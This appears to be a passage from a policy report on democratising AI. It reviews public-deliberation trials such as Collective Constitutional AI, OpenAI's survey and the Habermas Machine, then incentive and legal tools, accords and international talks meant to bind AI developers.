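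Supporters and critics of "democratising AI" often mean different things by the phrase. It can mean giving people cheap access to chatbots, letting users customise them, or letting citizens decide whether companies should build superintelligence. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat this confusion as separate from the question of whether democratising AI is desirable. They describe eight sceptical arguments as "traps" that look plausible but rest on misconceptions.

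### Experts, minorities and people without a vote

An article published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, argues that good collective decisions need judgments about values as well as technical knowledge. This gives the public a role even though most voters could not explain how a language model works, let alone judge whether it is safe. Engineers might estimate that a project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but their training does not equip them to decide whether cures for a billion people would justify that risk. Experts could therefore supply the estimates while the public decides what to do about them. However, whoever briefs the public can influence its decision. Citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly chosen group studies an issue and makes recommendations, try to limit this influence by hearing experts who disagree.

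A majority might also choose a goal that serves only itself. If 51% of people voted to keep all the gains from AI for themselves, the result would be unjust even though the vote was democratic. One safeguard is to guarantee some rights that no vote can remove. Another is to require support from groups that usually disagree, which some of the trials have attempted.

Future people cannot vote, although they may have the most to lose. Some governments have appointed someone to speak for them. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but cannot overrule them. *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), a Japanese experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, suggests that even someone playing the part of a representative can help. Groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more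 for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had the job of speaking for the later groups.

Nobody can ask future people whether such a representative's claims about them are right. Opposing sides can both claim to speak for them, whether they want faster AI because our descendants will want cures or a pause because our descendants will want to exist. A representative is therefore most useful for defending interests that almost any future person would share, such as being alive and being able to correct our mistakes.

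People in other countries can be consulted, but they usually have no vote where the AI companies are based. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* sets out five ways to include citizens in global decisions, such as having them review AI summits and scientific reports. One precedent is "We, the Internet", a project in which more than 5,500 people in 77 countries discussed the future of the internet, according to Democracy Without Borders.

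Governments have begun their own discussions of AI governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries, attended a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Most represented governments or organisations, so the meeting did not consult a cross-section of the public. Before the meeting, Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed a separate track for citizens.

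### The will of humanity

The most ambitious proposal would collect everyone's wishes and use them to steer both institutions and machines. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines a person's will as their final, considered preferences among all possible futures, which determine what they voluntarily do. The "will of humanity" is the set of all these individual wills. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, it begins with what people actually want, not with what they would want if they were wiser.

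Konya and colleagues would store the information in a table called a *will matrix*, with a row for each living person and a column for each *item*, which could be a wish, a moral principle or a video of a possible future. Each cell records how well the item fits that person's will. To find out how much someone would like a particular future, a computer multiplies each of that person's scores by how well the item describes that future and adds up the results.

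An invented example has two items, "cheap electricity" and "no new power stations near homes". Future A provides all of the first and none of the second, so it scores 1 and 0. Future B provides half of the first and all of the second, so it scores 0.5 and 1.

| | Cheap electricity | No new power stations | Fit with future A | Fit with future B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
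| Ben | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two people prefer different futures, and the matrix does not determine which to choose. Adding up the scores favours A, by 1.4 to 1.3. Giving priority to the less satisfied person favours B, because the lowest score is 0.6 under B and 0.4 under A. Konya and colleagues explicitly take no position on which rule is right, so their proposal supplies the information for a collective choice but leaves open how to combine people's preferences, which Arrow's theorem shows to be difficult.

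Konya and colleagues are stricter about how to collect the information. They hold that people reveal their will only through voluntary actions whose effect on the future they understand, so a survey that cannot change anything does not measure anyone's will. Elections qualify because voters know what their votes will do. Online consultations can qualify too, and the paper cites one that influenced Taiwan's rules on ride-sharing and another that supported United Nations peacemaking in Libya.

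The matrix is far too large for people to complete. If everyone contributed one item and spent an entire year rating items at ten seconds each, they would fill only 0.04% of it. Software would have to predict nearly all the ratings from people's answers, much as a streaming service predicts which films a viewer will like.

Institutions and AI systems would then choose actions that fit the matrix, but they would need different parts of it. A parliament passes only a few laws at a time, so it would mostly need wishes that are widely shared, stable and about public matters. An AI agent taking millions of actions a minute would need information on many more subjects. It would also need to know where people disagree, since that helps show which actions some of them would oppose. Konya and colleagues want the signal to be a public good that everyone regards as legitimate. They hope that better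 AI will improve the measurement, and that better measurement will help people keep AI under control.

Konya and colleagues think this may be the only target for the most powerful systems that is certain to preserve humanity's ability to choose its future. But some of what people want rests on factual mistakes, so the researchers suggest giving priority to well-informed wishes and to things people want for their own sake. Somebody would then have to decide which wishes are well informed. The matrix also leaves out future people, because it adds a row only when a person is born.

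### Writing a chatbot's rules with the public

Several groups have tested public decision-making on a much smaller scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to technology, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two organizations recruited 1,002 adults, chosen to match the country by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. On a website called Polis, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

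The researchers then looked for statements that people with opposing views both supported. Their method has three steps:

1. Software compares everyone's votes and places people who voted alike close together on a map.
2. It divides the map into clusters, or opinion groups. In this trial there were two, and the larger was nearly twice the size of the smaller.
3. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that would agree, and multiplies the shares together. The result is the statement's *group-aware consensus*.

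Multiplying the shares means that strong support in one group cannot easily make up for opposition in the other. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300:

| | Support in large group | Support in small group | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

An ordinary vote would rank the first statement above the second, but this method does the opposite. Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723. If two groups favour a statement equally, about 85% of each group must support it to reach that score.

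*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The method protects a large minority that votes as a bloc, but it would not protect 20 people with a rare disability. They are too few to form a cluster, so a rule could pass even if all of them opposed it. The method also drops whatever divides the groups, which is a sensible way to find common ground but can leave the most important disagreements unsettled.

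Participants in this trial did not disagree much. On a typical statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues turned the chosen statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

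To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. The models were about equally good at mathematics and language. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When a user asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve, though people would probably have disagreed most about those.

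The public's model was an experiment, but one result reached a product. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle about disability rights that came from this research.

A related process has worked in a much harder setting. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders answered questions anonymously and rated one another's answers. Software ranked the answers by how well they bridged the two sides, language models helped turn them into joint statements, and the participants voted on the results. The vote is a useful safeguard because a summary can misstate what people meant. But peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, so the method might find much less of it among other Israelis and Palestinians.

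### OpenAI's grants and survey

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. Each team's experiment had to include at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the teams' reports and heard from about half of them. Most teams had built variations on Polis, in which a representative sample votes on general principles for a single general-purpose model.

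People can agree on general principles because doing so commits them to little. One team used a chatbot to ask people why they held their views, hoping to find the values beneath political slogans. Moats and Ganguly point out that Republicans and Democrats might both agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but this would hardly help a chatbot answer a question. Another team, Case Law for AI, asked people to judge specific cases instead. In one, a user asks what to do about a guest who will not leave. The team changed details such as the guest's gender, the US state and the length of the stay to see when people wanted a different answer.

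A third team, Recursive Public, thought that emphasizing consensus too much could hide the range of opinion, so it grouped related statements by theme and showed the disagreements. A long-term goal for AI might need all of these approaches. People could agree on a principle, test it on hard cases and record what they still disputed.

OpenAI had said in advance that the results would not be binding. It did not interfere with the teams' work and later invited some to collaborate. But many teams told Moats and Ganguly that the company did not seem very interested in the results, and some suspected it already had a plan.

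A 2025 survey had a clearer effect. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

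The 80% figure may partly reflect the model's training, not only public support for the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to its rules. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that people comparing single answers would not notice, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. Such dangers are a good reason not to adopt every popular answer automatically. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the replies and made the final decision, and it did not ask the participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant.

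### The Habermas Machine

Voting on statements gives people little chance to change one another's minds. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to help with this and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that free and rational discussion tends towards agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with a total of 5,734 people in Britain, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

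In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses those predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The five people rank the statements, criticise the winner in private, and then rank a revised set.

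Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators, whom they had trained and offered a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would do better than an experienced negotiator. The machine's speed may matter more in a large consultation, since it produced statements in seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

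The discussions also increased agreement. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group that split 80% to 20% scored 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but it did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests that the mediation caused the increase. Even so, after 60% of the discussions, participants reported that their views had not changed.

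On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, and the machine's first statement gave that view a weight of 29%. After people criticised the statement, the weight rose to 36%. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this as over-weighting the minority. Whether that is a fault depends on what a fair statement should do, because a minority may need extra weight if the majority will win any later vote.

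The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. It met for an hour a week for three weeks. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements had caused the changes. But the assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group that began with a false belief could have agreed on a statement that contained it.

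Critics question whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. A statement that everyone can accept may be useful for a town planning its bus routes, but in a debate about whether to build superintelligence, it might hide that a third of the group was frightened. Asking a machine made by an AI company to mediate that debate also creates an obvious conflict of interest, even if the machine performed fairly on Brexit.

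### Asking the world about AI

The widest public discussion of AI is the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes, participants answered questions and responded to one another's answers. They said how they used AI, whether they trusted it and what future they wanted from it. According to Agnew, the organisation's research director, nearly one person in five thought it acceptable to form a romantic relationship with an AI.

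Each round had only about 1,000 participants, very few to represent the world. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores the samples from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the world's population. They scored above 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. The last score means that about two thirds of the sample would have to belong to different categories for an exact match. A low score is partly unavoidable, because there are more such categories than participants. The dialogues can therefore show broad patterns, but not the views of a specific group such as young women in Malawi.

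A much smaller group discussed the purpose of AI in greater depth. In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland on what role people wanted AI to play in society. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens agreed on 20 proposals, and that the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The assembly shows that ordinary people can discuss the question and produce recommendations, but 40 people from part of a rich country cannot answer it for humanity.

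### What the public has been allowed to decide

These trials are often described together as democratic control of AI, but the participants were answering very different questions:

| Trial | Subject | Effect on a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | How a chatbot should behave | One principle added to Claude's constitution |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | Mostly how a chatbot should behave | No binding effect |
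| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Which chatbot answers are better | Some changes to OpenAI's rules |
| Habermas Machine, published 2024 | British public policy | None |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | How people use AI, and what they want from it | No binding effect |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The role of AI in society | Recommendations only |

Of the six trials, those that changed an AI system dealt with how a chatbot should behave and what limits it should have. The two that came closest to addressing the purpose of AI had no power over any developer. None of the six let the public decide whether a company should build superintelligence, how much risk it may take or who should receive the gains.

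Trials have focused on how chatbots should answer partly because those decisions are easier to act on. Developers can turn a preference about answers into training data within weeks, whereas no single company could carry out a decision about how the world should share the benefits of AI. These smaller trials also taught researchers how to recruit people, summarise their views and protect minorities, all skills a larger process would need. But agreement that a chatbot should be honest is poor evidence that people would agree about extinction or inequality, where they have much more to lose.

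The choice of question can also exclude people. Anthropic's participants knew that their statements would become rules for a chatbot. Someone who thought that nobody should build such chatbots could help shape the rules but had no effective way to vote against building one. Moats and Ganguly argue that an open process must allow people to conclude that their community does not need AI.

### Consultation without power

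Consultation can make a company's decisions look legitimate while leaving all the power with the company. Marci Harris, who runs the civic technology organisation POPVOX, says that an exercise cannot be democratic unless its result is binding, and that without something at stake it is only "market research". Researchers call narrow consultations that help a company avoid regulation "participation washing". OpenAI cited a paper on this danger when it announced its grants.

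The charge could be true even if everyone acted in good faith. Moats and Ganguly do not doubt the ten teams' intentions, and OpenAI described the programme as a pilot from the start. OpenAI also published its data and listed the weaknesses of its own method, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to do. Advice can also change decisions without being binding, as the 2025 survey did.

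Still, the company's power to choose among the results matters. If a developer adopts the public's suggestions only when they cost it little, it can truthfully say that it listened, even though the public changed nothing the developer cared about. The Collective Intelligence Project, which organises the Global Dialogues, acknowledges in *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, that oversight exists in principle but "usable leverage remains limited".

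Outsiders could test whether a company's consultation was more than publicity. Before it began, the company would say which decisions were open and how much support would change them. Afterwards, it would publish every proposal it rejected, with its reasons, and let the participants reply. The test would be most informative if the public asked for something that cost the company money.

OpenAI's survey meets only part of this test, since the company explained some of its decisions but had not said in advance what would count as enough support. The survey also did not give participants the kind of control described in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says OpenAI is investing in collective alignment to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The thousand participants ranked chatbot answers, and the company was free to ignore their rankings.

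## How a collective decision could bind developers

OpenAI could have ignored its survey without consequence. To change what companies build, a collective decision has to affect either what a project earns or what the law allows. Payments, taxes and publicly funded work change what projects earn, while licences, thresholds and bans limit what developers may do. Each approach can fill gaps left by the other. A fine for dangerous models will not make anyone look for the early signs of disease. A prize for medical research could encourage that work, but it will not stop a company that expects to earn a trillion dollars from a dangerous model.

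### Paying for work that companies neglect

The firm in the earlier example can fund either a writing assistant, which it values at 30.2, or research on the early signs of disease. The research would be worth 1,000 to society in twenty years, or 61.1 today at the firm's 15% discount rate. The firm would keep only 2% of that benefit, so the research is worth just 1.2 to it today. It would choose the research if someone paid it more than about 29 today, or if it could keep about 50% of the benefit, since half of 61.1 is slightly more than 30.2.

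Stronger patents could raise the firm's share, but only by letting it charge for knowledge that people could otherwise use freely. A payment avoids that problem, though its size depends on when the firm receives it:

| When the firm is paid | Payment needed | Cost today to a society that discounts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29 | 29 |
| In year 5, for reaching a milestone | 58 | 53 |
| In year 20, for success | 475 | 320 |

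All three payments are worth the same to the firm, but society pays far more for the last one because it has to compensate the firm for waiting twenty years. However, a firm paid at the start keeps the money even if the research fails. Paying at the milestone is a sensible compromise if reaching it predicts success, which is also what makes a surrogate endpoint useful in a cancer trial.

An *advance purchase commitment* is a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet or is in short supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. Manufacturers received extra money for early doses and in return agreed to a low price for later ones. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that more than 150 million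 children were immunised, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But companies had nearly finished developing the vaccines when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can start twenty years of research.

The funders could also specify exactly what they would buy. "Benefits to humanity" is too vague for this purpose, so a society that agreed on a long-term goal would still have to translate it into products or results that an independent judge could recognise.

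### Charging for harm

Taxes are a poor way to encourage neglected research. A tax on the writing assistant would have to take 96% of the firm's return before the firm preferred the disease research, and at that rate the firm would probably do something else altogether.

They work better against harm. The software update that earned a social network 10 and did 25 in damage to everyone else would lose the company 15 if it had to pay a tax equal to the damage. If another update did the same damage but earned 40, the company would release it and pay the tax. Society would gain 15 overall, although the people harmed would be no better off unless they received some of the tax.

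Liability works in a similar way, except that courts set the charge after the damage is done. It gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected liability is only $10 billion. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to being far worse, which is hard with so little experience of AI disasters.

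### Public models and shared profits

A government can also do the neglected work itself. It doesn't need to capture the benefit, so it can value the disease research at 673, its full value to society today. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with openly available code and weights. The United States has lent computing power to academic researchers through a pilot scheme since 2024.

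These projects let researchers pursue aims that no company would fund, but they spend far less than the leading companies. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that a laboratory will pursue a public aim, since a ministry may judge it by its publications or headlines.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that a company promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, the company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with an annual profit of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion.

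Companies might sign such a clause because each thinks it is unlikely to have to pay much. Promising everyone a share of the winner's profits could also make rivals less hostile, which lowers the risk of disaster in the race model. But the clause settles only how to share the gains, so it would not change a firm's choice between the writing assistant and the disease research.

A company also has the most to gain from getting out of its promise when the payment falls due. OpenAI made a similar promise to cap investors' returns, and removed the cap as the company's value rose sharply. A windfall clause would be much stronger as a contract with an outside body that could sue for the money.

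### Licences, thresholds and conditional bans

A *licensing system* requires developers to get approval before they train or release a model, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. A *capability threshold* places extra duties only on developers of models above some level of ability, or a level of computing power used as a stand-in for ability. A *conditional ban* forbids a technology until someone shows that stated conditions have been met.

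The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, already sets a legal threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The European Commission can fine a developer that ignores these duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to withdraw the model. The Act covers safety and rights but lets developers decide what their models are for.

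California may go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published experts' recommendations in November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers can ignore these proposals unless they become law. California has already passed laws on independent verification bodies and a register of AI auditors, which would give the state people to carry out the tests.

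OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence does not specify who would enforce them. OpenAI does give a good reason to have an enforcer. It argues that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, and it says its own September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known proposal for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Well over 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

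The second condition, "public buy-in", would let the public refuse the technology altogether, which none of the trials of public decision-making did. But the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. If 70% of researchers thought superintelligence was safe and 30% expected a catastrophe, one government might see a broad consensus and another a serious dispute. Public buy-in could mean a vote in the country where the developer is based or in every country that shares the risk.

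The Institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI after such proof with people who would never accept it. Proof is also a stricter test than the Statement's scientific consensus, because scientists often agree without proof. The poll is good evidence that many Americans want developers to meet a high standard first, but weaker evidence that they support the Statement's exact terms, and it did not cover other countries.

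Support for tighter rules in general is also broad. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Some of these respondents may still oppose a ban.

The people who signed the Statement were self-selected, and developers can legally ignore it. The same is true of any open letter, including "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. Such letters can make it easier to pass a law that does bind developers.

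### The White House accord

The American government has mostly asked companies to limit themselves. An executive order from June asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess leading models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The scheme is voluntary, and officials gained no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

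On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the accord has four layers:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
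- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor** also assesses whether they work as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the whole arrangement.

An auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" is testing a company against intentions it may have written itself. A company that intends to detect only half of all hacking attempts, and does so, could pass the audit. The minimum standards therefore matter more than the number of layers, and the companies are writing those standards too. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they agreed to meet regularly to write them.

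By early December the accord had set deadlines but produced few results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January as well.

Breaking the accord carries no direct penalty, but Arnold & Porter point out that regulators or private parties might sue a company for deceptive practices if it failed to keep its public commitments. Securities regulators could act if a listed company had misled investors. Government contracts might also begin to require the four layers, and courts might treat them as the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. All of this depends on someone deciding to bring a case or rewrite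 a contract.

An executive order that Trump signed on the same day has even less effect on developers. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but imposes no duties on companies and contains no penalties. Both terms currently have the same legal definition, which is broad enough to cover an email spam filter, so a ban on "superintelligence" under that definition would forbid nearly all AI. The order also calls for a draft of a new statutory definition within 60 days, but only Congress can adopt one. If it did, the definition's wording could determine which systems a later limit covered.

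In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter has it consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn many of the accord's ideas into law, according to Crowell & Moring.

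### Talks between governments

International discussions have produced even fewer obligations. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the American announcement included a channel for handling AI incidents. Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent companies in either country from training models.

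In February 2026, the United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI over American objections. The panel assesses evidence for governments but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July, lets governments compare approaches without requiring them to adopt any.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, but not to impose rules on companies. MeriTalk contrasts the first summit's Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which focused heavily on safety, with this year's New Delhi Declaration, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".

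In December 2026 the main initiatives compare as follows:

| Initiative | Goal or limit? | Who decided it? | What happens to a developer who ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Limit | Elected governments and the European Parliament | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model |
| California's recommendations | Limit | Experts whom the governor convened | Nothing yet; a shutdown order if they become law |
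| Statement on Superintelligence | Limit, with conditions for lifting it | An advocacy group and its signatories | Nothing |
| White House accord | Limit | The president and six companies | No direct penalty, but possible lawsuits or lost contracts |
| Order on "Super Intelligence" | Neither | The president | Nothing, since it binds only agencies |
| US–China dialogue | Neither | Two governments | Nothing |
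| UN panel and dialogue | Neither | UN member states | Nothing |

None of the seven specifies a purpose for advanced AI. Governments find it easier to agree on limits than on a purpose, because people with incompatible hopes for AI can all oppose a model that attacks hospitals.

### Rivals abroad

Opponents of binding limits often argue that a country that restrains its own companies will lose to one that does not. This objection applies mainly to licences and bans, because prizes and public research add work without stopping any. American companies lead the field, so the United States would lose more than its rivals even if every country halted equally.

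Supporters of an international agreement reply that governments could check whether others were complying. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Very large data centres are also hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and monitor how developers use them.

Earlier treaties show how much such checks matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and every country eventually joined.

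AI would be harder to police than refrigerants. Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power weakens over time unless governments keep lowering it. Inspections could also expose valuable secrets. The objection is therefore a strong one against strict limits in one country alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that China and the United States could both verify.

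Companies that agree among themselves to limit AI development may face antitrust suits. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A law that set the same limit for every developer would limit them without a private agreement.

### Power in the hands of governments

A government with the power to license AI could abuse that power. It might approve its supporters' models and block its critics', or forbid companies from building dangerous systems while its own military builds them in secret. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives some basis for this fear.

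Officials can also draw up rules with the largest companies and leave everyone else out. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported that the White House had met the leading developers in August about rules for the most advanced models but had not published the rules, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Companies that haven't seen the rules can't challenge them, and the public can't tell whose interests the rules serve.

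Defenders of regulation reply that leaving the decision to companies also concentrates power, in people nobody elected. Regulation would concentrate less power if a legislature set the limits, independent bodies tested the models and courts heard appeals. Making the rules public and applying the limits to the armed forces too would remove two of the easiest ways to abuse that power. This arrangement would be slower than a single powerful agency, which matters if a model is already attacking other computers. A narrow power to order an emergency shutdown, followed by a quick court review, would allow a fast response and keep most of the protection against abuse.

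However, constitutional safeguards work only if officials obey them. In a country without independent courts, a licensing agency could strengthen the ruler regardless of its rules. The case for government control is therefore stronger in some countries than others, which makes a uniform worldwide system harder to defend.

### Benefits delayed

A ban could also block things people badly need. An article in Persuasion, responding to Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty against superintelligence, points out that AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it. It makes the same argument about asteroids, climate change and the collapse of supply chains.

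A ban on superintelligence would still allow most AI, including single-purpose systems like AlphaFold. How much that helps depends on whether developing the best vaccines requires a general system, which nobody knows. The article opposes banning the technology outright, but it favours having experts "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, which amounts to licensing.

Delaying advanced AI could mean losing people it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would immediately prevent all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. With more realistic hopes for the technology, a smaller reduction would be enough. But a delay that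 didn't improve safety research would lose lives and achieve nothing, so any pause should come with a plan for using the time.

A government that restricted the most dangerous systems could reduce what people lose by waiting if it spent more on specialised medical AI and on getting existing treatments to people who cannot afford them.
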